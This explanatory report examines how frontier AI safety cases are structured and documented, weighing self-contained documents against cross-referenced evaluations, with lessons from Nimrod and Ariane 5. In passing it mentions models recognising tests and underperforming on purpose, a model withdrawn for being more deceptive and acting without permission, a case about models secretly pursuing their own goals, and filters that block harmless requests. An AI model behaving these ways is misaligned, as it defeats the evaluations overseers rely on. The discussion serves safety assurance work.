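# Documenting frontier AI safety cases: self-contained documents and cross-referenced evaluations

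## Safety cases and the documents that carry them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for use in a stated setting. Engineers have written them for decades for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and more recently for self-driving cars. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have started to write safety cases, or documents with other names that serve part of the same purpose. These documents rely heavily on evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers often report the evaluations elsewhere, which raises the question of whether a document arguing that a model is safe should contain everything a reader needs to judge it or may point to results in other documents.

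Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Under the older approach, a regulator wrote design rules and a company showed that it had followed them. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case shifts the burden to the developer, who has to argue that the outcome is acceptable to a reviewer who starts by assuming that it isn't.

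### Scope, objective, argument, evidence

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published an early account of how safety cases could work for AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). The paper divides a safety case into four parts.

The scope specifies which system the case covers, with which safeguards, who can access it, and for how long. It should also list the changes that would call for an updated case. An argument about a model that people can access only through the company's servers doesn't carry over to the same model once anyone can download it.

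The objective defines "safe enough." One example from Buhl and colleagues is a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) deliberately avoided such a number in their example case for cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, because they thought that tying test results to a numerical risk would suggest a rigour that current methods can't deliver. Early cases will probably rely on proxies for risk, such as a level of dangerous capability that the model must not reach.

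The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explains why the evidence bears on each one. It is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues fault the cyberattack template for this omission, because its claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two.

Evidence is anything that supports the smallest claims. It can include test results, expert judgement, reports from people hired to break the safeguards, and the company's plans for handling incidents.

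### A worked example

A safety case might claim that a model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI sets one of its danger thresholds at nearly the same point. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, a model crosses this threshold if it gives someone with basic technical training real help towards a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

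Goemans and colleagues use a method that also works here. They go from an objective to a risk model, then to a harmless stand-in task, and finally to a test.

1. The scope might be the model as it runs in the company's chat app, with web search on, for one year. The objective is that it stays below the line.
2. The risk model names a threat actor and a route to harm: a novice who has to plan, obtain material and carry out laboratory work. The developer now claims that the model adds little at each stage. This step depends on a side-claim, that the list of stages is complete.
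3. Nobody can let a novice build a weapon to see what happens, so the developer swaps in safe tasks that call on similar skills. Here the side-claim is that doing badly on the safe tasks means doing badly on the real ones.
4. Then come the tests. The developer can compare the model's long answers with those of experts, or run an "uplift trial", in which some novices work with the model and others without it. METR notes that Anthropic used uplift trials for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, along with tests of how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen and a public set of biology questions called LAB-Bench.

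Suppose the two groups of novices do about equally well. That result supports the top claim only if every step in the argument connecting them holds, and steps can fail in well-known ways. The testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do. The model may have recognised the test and held back. The novices may have been less able than the people the developer is worried about. Safety engineers call such objections defeaters, and a good safety case includes them.

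Developers can no longer argue inability for the strongest models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Buhl and colleagues list three other arguments a developer in that position can make: that control measures stop the model from causing harm, that the model reliably behaves well even where it could do harm, or that other AI systems have checked it. Each needs different evidence, and when Buhl and colleagues wrote, the methods for supporting all three were much weaker than those for showing inability.

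### Documents that are easy to confuse

A document is a safety case because of its content. The other documents in this field are named after an occasion or an owner, and may or may not contain a safety argument.

A safety framework is a company-wide policy stating how the developer assesses and handles severe risks. METR counted twelve companies with one in December 2025. A company can have two. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). A framework sets risk thresholds for all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must show that the system complies with the framework and explain why compliance makes the system safe.

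A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that the developer publishes when it releases the model. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already make inability arguments, but without setting out the steps. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, describes safety cases and system cards as stages of one process, in which a developer may publish a safety case, invite outside audits of its claims, and then release a system card with the assessments. Tang complains that nobody outside the company can confirm that the system they are using is the one the card describes.

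An impact assessment identifies who a particular use of a system will affect and how. It often covers privacy or discrimination, which most safety cases for frontier AI omit. EU data protection law, for example, requires organisations to write one before they handle personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk.

A periodic report comes out on a schedule, whether or not there is a new model to announce. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess catastrophic risk across all its models in scope, are due every three to six months, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Such a report needs a coverage date, the date up to which it claims to be complete. (The EU's Model Report, which companies that sign its Code of Practice give to the AI Office, is a risk document for a single model.)

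| Document | Who writes it | For whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Its own staff, the public and, increasingly, regulators | Once, with later revisions |
| System card | The developer | Users, customers and outside researchers | At a model's release |
| Safety case | The developer, ideally through a dedicated team | A reviewer, then whoever decides: management, a board or a regulator | Before a major decision, with updates afterwards |
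| Impact assessment | Usually the organisation that will use the system | Its management, sometimes a regulator or the public | Before the use begins |
| Periodic report | The developer | Its leadership, outside reviewers and the public | At regular intervals |

### Four forms

Suppose the developer in the weapons example has written a forty-page account of its uplift trial. The developer could put that account in four places, each corresponding to a different form of document.

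A fully self-contained document includes all forty pages, so a reader can judge the conclusion without opening anything else. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues comes close, since it calls for every source of evidence, an explanation of how the developer produced it, and even the script that ran the evaluation.

A self-contained argument with referenced evidence keeps all the claims and reasoning in one document. It gives the trial's result in a sentence or two, followed by a cross-reference, a pointer to a supporting result or argument in another document. The reader can follow the whole argument but has to open the second document to judge the trial's quality.

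Some documents report only what has changed since an earlier one. For example, a developer might test a successor model, find the same trial result, and write that the rest of the old argument stands. Readers need the old argument to understand such a document. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 for its Claude Mythos model. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, read the new system card together with a set of modifications to an existing risk report. A changelog, which is a dated list of changes to a document and the reasons for them, is similar.

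Last, the argument can be a section inside a larger document, such as the biology chapter of a system card. The template by Goemans and colleagues is one such section, covering cyber risk as one branch of a full safety case, next to branches for weapons and for loss of control. The full case must also show that the list of risks is complete and that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. The template doesn't cover these two claims, so someone who reads only the cyber section hasn't checked them.

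Real documents mix these forms. A system card can contain one chapter that stands on its own and another that consists mostly of pointers.

### What changes in a "changing model"

All four forms need to account for the fact that a model's name does not reliably identify the system being run. The weights, system prompt, tools, computing power used at inference, safeguards and users can all change while the name stays the same.

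A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Further training changes them, and developers save fixed versions, called snapshots, along the way. Models with similar version numbers can behave quite differently. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, because the newer model was more deceptive in tests and more inclined to proceed without permission. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a press report that the company hopes to train the same base model further and build later versions from it.

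The system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Changing it takes no training at all.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats the frontier as shifting with tools, permissions and operating environments. Tools include web search, code execution, long-term memory and the software that lets a model work through long tasks. A safety case that is vague about these factors is hard to assess. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails.

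Standard tests cap inference compute, the amount of computation a model can use on a task after training. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests frontier models, found in 2026 that raising the cap changes the capability the tests measure, so a score applies to a model under a particular cap.

Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as filters, access limits and security of the weights. Developers can tighten or loosen them within days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was off the market for three weeks in 2026 after Amazon found a way round its protections. It came back with filters that also block some plainly harmless requests, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. Evaluation results for the old filters are weak evidence of how well the new ones work.

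Deployments also differ in who the users are. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to organisations working on cyber defence, a very different setting from general release. Even "internal use" can be ambiguous. DeepMind's case covered internal deployment, but the reviewers could not establish whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

Buhl and colleagues suggest building some of this into the scope. Their sketch includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training. Once gains use up that margin, the developer has to prepare a new case. They also suggest that developers name events that trigger an update, such as a new way of getting past the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues want more than updates after release, arguing that most AI safety cases start far too late,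 at the decision to deploy. In older industries, a safety case runs from the start of design until the system is retired.

### Safety cases at the end of 2026

Developers have moved towards safety cases this year but have not fully adopted them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI has also signed up four outside assessors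 and describes their first work as complementing its safety cases. Google DeepMind published its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but the outside reviewers could not tell whether it had informed the release decision or was a research exercise.

British law doesn't require safety cases for frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and listed the absence of safety evidence before release among ten critical gaps. It also noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator.

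The AI Security Institute has worked on safety cases since 2024. *Safety cases at AISI* starts from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires an argument that is compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given use in a given environment. The institute judged that nobody could yet write a full case of that kind for models much more advanced than those of the time, so it set out to write "sketches", which are detailed best guesses at the argument and evidence that a particular safety method would need. Its Alignment Team uses the sketches to find gaps in current methods and turn those gaps into well-defined problems for researchers in other fields.

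Four of the institute's researchers, including Buhl and Hilton, write in the undated post *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". They don't know how to word the top claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, or how far a test result generalises. They are also unsure whether capability tests bring out a model's full abilities, and whether future models might underperform on purpose.

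## The arguments for self-contained documents and for references

Whether a safety case includes its test results or refers to them in other documents affects how easily a reader can find the weak step in the argument, and how much work follows when a result turns out to be wrong. The choice does not help establish how far a result generalises.

Both layouts have defenders in older industries. Australia's offshore petroleum regulator requires a stand-alone safety case, while engineers in British military aviation have built safety cases out of separate modules that refer to one another. Buhl and colleagues discuss the question only briefly for frontier AI, so the AI versions of several arguments here are reconstructed from engineering practice and are marked as such.

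### The case for one document

NOPSEMA's *Safety case content and level of detail* (2022) is the Australian regulator's guidance for operators of offshore facilities and pipelines, whose safety cases must satisfy the regulations "without need to refer to other documents". An operator may still cite a fire study, but only the operator's description of it counts as part of the safety case, and the regulator won't ask for the study itself. The description has to give the key findings, explain why they matter, and note the assumptions and limits. So even under this rule, operators must make the argument self-contained and describe their references well, but they don't have to reproduce their sources in full. The same rule appears in NOPSEMA's *Vessel facilities subject to external hydrocarbon hazards*, and the changes listed in NOPSEMA's *Revision to Guidance Note* (2025) concern other things,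 such as emergency plans.

A self-contained document lets a reader check the whole inference from evaluation result to safety claim. In the uplift trial, the inference from the result to the claim that the model can't help anyone build a weapon depends on a risk model, a choice of tasks and an assumption about whom the novices represent. A reader who gets only one sentence on the result and a reference can't tell whether the testers left web search on. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the frameworks often omit one such step, how an evaluation result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. A developer writing a self-contained document would have to explain that step.

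A self-contained safety case that includes six evaluations of forty pages each has 240 pages before the argument begins, and reviewers can miss an assumption in a long document as easily as one behind a link. Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. The inquiry board's report, *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), found that the project partners had agreed to leave a calculation in the guidance software unprotected, but that the amount of documentation hid this from outside reviewers. NOPSEMA lists too much detail as a recurring fault, with examples such as operators who paste in an entire emergency plan or fire analysis. The argument from checking therefore justifies putting every claim and every step of reasoning in one place, but not reproducing every evaluation in full.

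A single document also makes clear what someone is signing. Once NOPSEMA accepts a safety case, the operator's statements in it become commitments, and the law forbids running the facility in a way that contradicts them. This works only if everyone knows which text is binding. A reconstructed version of this argument for AI is that the executive who approves a release should answer for everything the approval rests on, and shouldn't be able to blame another team's report afterwards. On Ariane, according to Lions, partners at several contractual levels made the faulty decision together. But including a trial report in the document an executive signs doesn't qualify the executive to judge the trial. It would be more realistic for the test team to sign for the trial and the executive to sign for relying on it to support a particular claim, a split that references suit quite well.

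Copying the evidence into the document also preserves it as it stood when the company made its decision. If a model does harm in June, investigators will want to know what evidence the company had when it made its decision in March, and they can't learn that from a link to an evaluation page that someone edited in April. This argument is also a reconstruction, and it applies only to links to pages that can change, because a reference to a numbered version with an archived copy preserves the evidence too. NOPSEMA already expects operators to identify each source uniquely, including its edition and year.

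The objection that references leave gaps between documents is harder to answer. Suppose the trial team assumes that the safeguards team will test whether novices can get round the filters, and the safeguards team assumes that the trial covered it. Nobody runs the test, yet each report looks complete to its own readers. The usual warning is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in 2006, where the parties to the safety case each trusted the others' work. An author who had to merge the two reports might notice the gap. But one long document with chapters by different teams can have the same gap. Strict referencing may expose it better than continuous prose, if each team must list the claims it hasn't supported.

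Readers of a self-contained document are never referred to a source they can't access. This matters a lot in biology, where the reports most relevant to the conclusion are often the ones a developer has most reason to keep private. But if a self-contained document is also public, the developer will remove the dangerous details for every reader, including the regulator. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies largely decide for themselves how much to disclose, and that some frameworks allow them to redact or summarise information for security or to protect intellectual property. They call for clear rules on redaction.

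### The case for references

Copies of the same text diverge over time. Even within a single safety case, NOPSEMA advises operators to describe a control measure in detail only once, though they may name it in several places, because duplication can lead to contradiction. The risk is greater across documents with different owners. If a developer copies a trial result into a system card, a safety case and a periodic report, and later corrects only two of them, a reader can't tell which figure is right. Dating each copy helps because a copy labelled as the result on 2 March is a record that can't go out of date, although a claim based on it can.

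Repetition also takes time. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) considers aircraft whose functions run on shared computers that engineers can reconfigure during the aircraft's life. Arguing the safety of every possible configuration would cost far too much, but arguing only one would give up the flexibility. When a safety case treats the system as one fixed whole, engineers often have to reassess all of it after a change, even though large parts don't need it. Buhl and colleagues also count record-keeping among the costs of AI safety cases, and suggest templates to reduce it.

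Templates encourage boilerplate, though. After a team has pasted in the same paragraph about test methods many times, probably nobody is reading it. This argument is a reconstruction, and defenders of self-contained documents can fairly reply that references become boilerplate just as easily. NOPSEMA's examples of insufficient detail include risk assessments that only refer to a study or promise to carry one out.

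References let a developer restrict access to sensitive detail while sharing the argument it supports more widely. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines a widely used way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. It lets the owner of an argument publish selected claims and keep the reasoning beneath them private, whether to protect intellectual property or to spare readers the complexity. Applying this to AI is again a reconstruction, but a public safety case could state that novices gained little from the model, while only a regulator and a few cleared reviewers could open the report that lists the tasks. This is better than deleting the list for everybody only if someone independent opens the report, so the public document has to identify the people who can.

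Another reconstructed argument for references concerns outside testers. A developer that copies a tester's findings into its own document chooses the extract and can lose the caveats. With a reference, the tester keeps control of the wording and can correct or withdraw it. The six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case, for example, published their criticisms in their own paper, where DeepMind doesn't control the wording. References also have a drawback for the reader of the safety case, because a tester who revises a report may not know which of the developer's claims depend on it. A short conclusion in the tester's own words, with a pointer to a fixed version of the full report, would serve both testers and readers reasonably well.

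### Twelve cases and six evaluations

The most practical argument for references is that a developer can correct an evaluation report once, and the correction applies to every safety case that cites it. Suppose a developer has 12 live safety cases for different deployments of one model, such as a chat app, a coding agent and internal research use, and each relies on the same 6 evaluations. Copying the evaluations into the cases would leave the developer with 72 copies to maintain, while referring to them would leave 6 reports and 72 links.

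When the test team finds a grading error in the uplift trial, someone has to make 12 corrections if the safety cases copy the result, but only one if they refer to it. The extra edits matter mostly because people miss some. If an editor overlooks one copy in twenty, the chance that at least one of the 12 cases still contains the old figure is about 46 per cent. If all six evaluations change, the chance of leaving at least one old figure is over 97 per cent.

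But correcting the figure in the trial report doesn't show which arguments still hold, so someone has to check whether each of the 12 claims still follows. Suppose the novices with the model originally completed 3 percentage points more tasks than the novices without it, and the corrected difference is 9 points. The argument for internal research use still holds, because it allowed a difference of up to 15 points on the grounds that the users are known employees. The argument for the chat app fails, because its limit was 5 points. A third case relies on filters and treats the trial as background, so the correction barely affects it.

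Suppose, using invented figures, that correcting a copy takes half an hour and re-checking a claim takes four hours. With 12 copies and 12 claims to re-check, copying takes 6 hours of editing and 48 hours of checking, or 54 hours in total. Referencing takes half an hour of editing and the same 48 hours of checking, which saves about 10 per cent of the time.

References can also make it easier to skip judging whether a conclusion still follows from the evidence. An editor who has to open all 12 cases to change a figure may notice that a conclusion no longer holds. If the cases link to the latest version instead, the evidence can change without anyone re-checking the conclusion. Linking to a fixed version prevents this, but each correction then requires updating 12 links. The problem is worse when documents cite one another at fixed versions, because, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group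 warns, a single change can lead to revisions throughout the set. The group suggests considering a separate index that records which versions belong together. The developer could require a reviewer to re-check a case's claim before anyone changes its entry in the index. This would still avoid most of the repeated editing.

Reviewers have to assess a safety case's argument, not just check that its links open. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the European Space Agency's list of what to change after the Ariane failure, calls for outside participants in reviews, and for reviews that weigh "the substance of arguments" instead of confirming that somebody ran the verifications.

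### Modules and contracts

Safety engineers can control links of this kind by using modular safety cases. Each module has its own claims, argument, evidence and context, which is the set of conditions under which the claims hold. In Goal Structuring Notation, a claim is called a "goal", and an "away goal" is a claim that one module uses and another supports. The author repeats the claim word for word but, instead of copying its support, names the module that contains it.

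In an example from Kelly, an engineer argues that a system is safe because functions A, B and C are each safe. This argument works only if the functions are independent, so the engineer adds an away goal, "All functions are independent", which a separate module has to establish. If that module doesn't establish it, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the arguments about A, B and C are all sound.

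For modules to fit together, their owners have to publish what Kelly calls an interface. It lists the claims the module supports, with the evidence and context behind them, as well as every claim that still needs support and everything the author has borrowed from another module. This rule reveals the gap between the trial team and the safeguards team, because each would have to declare the filter test as something it needs from elsewhere.

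A contract then records which claim in one module supports which claim in another, and the context in which the two are compatible. The idea comes from software, where a programmer specifies the conditions a component needs and what it must do when those conditions are met. Before engineers accept a contract, the Working Group's standard has them check whether the claim offered matches the claim that needs support, whether the contexts are compatible, whether the cited items exist in the other module, and whether the support is strong enough.

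As long as the contract still holds, a module's owner can rewrite its argument or swap its evidence without changing the modules that depend on it. Kelly advises authors to state the limit they would accept rather than the result they would like, and outcomes rather than methods, since both leave more room for change. In the 12-case example, suppose every case needs only the claim that the difference stays under 10 points. The corrected figure is 9, so the claim still holds and each re-check takes minutes. All 12 cases still need a re-check, because someone has to confirm that 10 points was the right limit for each case and that the test conditions fit.

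A reference to another document fails if it leaves out a condition that the evidence depends on. In the standard's example, a claim that some property must hold seven days a week rests on a module whose support covers only Monday to Friday. The contract is invalid even if the evidence for those five days is excellent. For the uplift trial, the equivalent would be a safety case for a chat app with web search on that relies on a trial the testers ran with web search off. The trial report is accurate, and "The model gives novices no meaningful help" is a fair summary of it, but anyone who repeats that sentence in the chat app's safety case without saying that web search was off is making a false argument.

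Conditions on a claim can also appear where a reader wouldn't look. In *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues describe a trial of the method, funded by the UK Ministry of Defence, on an aircraft system. In one simplified example, the software applications must communicate only by approved routes, and a module about the computing architecture contains a claim that seems to guarantee this. Further down, a note restricts the supporting argument to two partitions of the computer, p and q. A reader who saw only the top claim would think it covered every partition. Fenn and colleagues conclude that a contract has to collect the conditions in the supporting argument that narrow a claim, as well as those the claim inherits from higher up in the argument.

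On Ariane 5, the limit was missing from the specification. The rocket's guidance unit was practically the same as the one on Ariane 4. Engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow when the software converted them to whole numbers. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large margin. This reasoning was wrong for one of the three, a measure of horizontal motion, on Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup ran identical software, so it could not take over. Lions's board thought that a declaration of the unit's operating limits "should be mandatory for every mission-critical device", and that it would have revealed the mismatch. Kelly cites the accident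 as an example of the harm that undeclared context can cause.

The method has limits that matter for AI. Kelly wanted engineers to confirm that the contexts of two modules are consistent. When the avionics companies tried this, they found that contexts from different fields almost never match. For example, the architecture team's conditions may refer to operating modes that the applications team has never heard of. Fenn and colleagues propose a more workable test, in which the supporting claim must satisfy the other claim in that other claim's context, and all the conditions must be able to hold at once. They also found that Kelly's contract, a table, had no room for the reasoning that connects two claims, so they wrote the contract as a small argument instead. They still considered matching contexts an unsolved problem. The 2021 standard calls it "extremely difficult" to know which conditions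 to record for a complex system.

Kelly notes that engineers can reason about the modules of a safety case separately only as far as they can show that the parts of the system are independent. An aircraft computer has partitions designed to keep its parts independent. A language model uses the same weights for biology, coding and its behaviour under supervision, so further training could plausibly affect all 6 evaluations at once. The developer would then have to re-check 72 links, however clear the contracts between modules were.

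### What a reference has to carry

These failures show what a reader needs from a reference to an evaluation. The list below reconstructs those needs for AI, using the uplift trial as an example.

| The reference gives | Without it | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Document version | The evidence can change after the decision | Uplift trial report, version 1.3, archived 2 March |
| Model snapshot | A reader may apply the result to another model with the same name | Snapshot saved on 14 February |
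| Test settings | A sound result can end up supporting a claim about different conditions | Web search off, filters off, fixed compute cap |
| The claim it supports | Nobody can judge whether the evidence is strong enough | Novices with the model complete fewer than 10 points more tasks |
| Who may read it | A private report may have had no independent reader | Summary public; full report open to the regulator and two named reviewers |
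| When it lapses | The developer may rely on the result indefinitely | On further training, a change of tools or a correction to the grading |

The report version and the model snapshot are separate entries because a team can correct a report about an old snapshot, or train a new snapshot without changing the report. Using the wrong version of a document is a common enough mistake that the standard's worked example, an insulin pump, includes a claim that any remaining doubt about whether engineers had the correct version of the design document is acceptable.

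Test settings correspond to the Monday-to-Friday condition and are the entry most likely to be incomplete. The standard mentions tests on a processor that runs at a different speed from the one in the finished product. For a language model, the obvious counterpart is the cap on inference compute. A developer can't list every setting, but it can list those it has reason to think would change the result and say which of them differ in the deployment.

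The claim has to be exact because a report can support a weak claim but not a strong one. "See the uplift trial" leaves the reader to guess which claim the developer meant. The standard also advises module authors to consider giving a claim a new identifier when they change its scope, so that older references don't change meaning unnoticed.

From all six entries, a reader learns only which source the developer relied on and within what limits. NOPSEMA's rule also requires a description of the findings, their significance and their weaknesses, so that the reader can follow the argument without opening the source. For a forty-page trial report, this description takes perhaps a page. Because it is a copy, it may no longer match the source if the source is revised, which is a reason to keep it short and to date it.

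The lapse condition takes the most thought. For a whole safety case, it can be a margin like that in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which allows further training using up to about a tenth of the computing power used in pre-training. A reference to a single evaluation can have a narrower trigger, such as switching on web search. But the people who switch on web search for a product may never have read the trial report, and its writers may not know which products rely on it. The team that owns an evaluation therefore needs a list of every case that cites it. Fenn and colleagues wanted a similar record for aircraft, showing which published claims other modules actually use, so that engineers could tell whom a change would affect.

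## The Nimrod aircraft safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review of the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

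The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, attributes the fire to fuel that most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay next to a fuel tank and ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had built up this danger over twenty years by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the pipes ran at 400 degrees and that the bay had no fire suppression system. The safety case did not address the missing system.

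### Who wrote the safety case and who read it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in 2001. BAE Systems, the defence manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft, carried out the last. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, took part, and Haddon-Cave found that very few people there knew the safety case existed.

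The authors inherited the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise. Those 30 years were also weak evidence of safety. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so the aircraft had flown in the configuration that caught fire for less than half of that time, and the RAF had flown it harder since the late 1990s. Haddon-Cave describes a wider habit of this kind in safety cases for old military aircraft. Their authors searched decades-old design and compliance documents and assessed the aircraft as designed, ignoring its age and wear.

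According to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, carried both labels, so the two groups overlap. For many open hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and signed off without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The project team then graded the remaining hazards itself and marked H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another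 Nimrod, XV227. According to the Review, this should have served as a warning.

When the Review came out, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised unreservedly (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009).

BAE Systems' reports showed that the work on H73 was unfinished. Copying those reports into one larger document would not have helped signatories who didn't read them, and it might have made H73 harder to find. A single line on the signature page giving the share of hazards still open would have been much harder to miss. But BAE Systems controlled the presentation and chose to leave that figure out, so someone else would have had to get it from the hazard records. That was QinetiQ's job, and its signature made the work look independently checked when it wasn't.

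### The safety case and the safety case report

British defence procurement separates the safety case from the safety case report, which is the document that people sign. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56, requires the contractor to maintain and refine the safety case, meaning the argument and all the evidence behind it, throughout the contract. The report summarises the safety case "at a particular instant in time". It must also describe the progress of the safety work and identify risks that need management's attention.

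This edition of the standard appeared after the accident, but the practice is older, and the Ministry still follows it. According to the Ministry of Defence's internal procedure *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2007), the two are separate because nobody can approve a body of evidence that keeps growing. Officials instead approve the report, which describes that evidence at a known date. In the Ministry's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the safety case still brings together all of a project's safety information, and the report summarises the arguments.

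With this division, a report can make a self-contained argument without including all the evidence. A reader should be able to follow the reasoning from the report, see which hazards remain open and decide whether the conclusion is justified. Someone who doubts a number can go to the larger body of evidence, where the 2007 standard requires the contractor to record every assumption, judgement and calculation behind a risk estimate, in enough detail for a reviewer to reconstruct it. The contractor must also record any dependence on another organisation there. A Nimrod report that met the standard's description would have had to cover the open hazards, because they were the sort of risk that needed management's attention.

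The body of evidence continues to change after officials approve the report. For example, the reference list of the *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), written for another RAF aircraft, cites version 1.0 of both an earlier safety case report and a safety programme plan. A note beside each entry records that the document's owners later updated it to issue 2. The notes are good record-keeping and give the newer version's reference number, but they don't show whether the update changed anything the Tornado argument depends on.

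*Safety Case Development*, an early paper on practice in the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries, describes the typical safety case as a single linear document that summarises and links results from other documents. Long before the Nimrod accident, it warned that the volume of low-level analysis could make the main argument unclear.

### The Review's remedy

Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry to keep safety cases but change how it produced them. He recommended one concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, covering its whole life and backed by a single risk register. He intended the new name to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He wanted the regulator or the armed services to write the Risk Case themselves instead of paying a contractor, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He summed up his criteria as SHAPED: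 succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be "document-lite" because they had become too bulky. He lists a dozen faults common in military safety cases, several of which concern their size. Consultants padded them to justify invoices and to give them what he calls a "thud factor". Trivial hazards got as much space as catastrophic ones, and he had seen argument diagrams that were yards long. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had already concluded that a safety case didn't need to set out the assessment of every individual risk, as long as it identified the methods and where to find the details.

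Cullen's advice alone would allow a thin document made up of references to other documents. Haddon-Cave guards against this by repeating a warning from Tim Kelly, the safety engineer whose work on modular safety cases was discussed in the previous section. Kelly describes authors who claim that they have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and then refer the reader to the hazard log, although the real argument is less straightforward. Such a claim is short enough to meet any length limit, but it leaves out the reasoning a reviewer needs to question. On the Nimrod, a reviewer who followed such a reference would have found 40 per cent of the hazards open.

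The remedy is therefore a short argument that discusses the worst hazards directly, with one register behind it for the rest. This avoids both padding and references that nobody follows. The drawback is that the author has to decide which hazards are the worst, and the Nimrod safety case misjudged H73. To address this, Haddon-Cave proposed involving the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft every day. He also complained that auditors examined the process of writing a safety case and not its substance.

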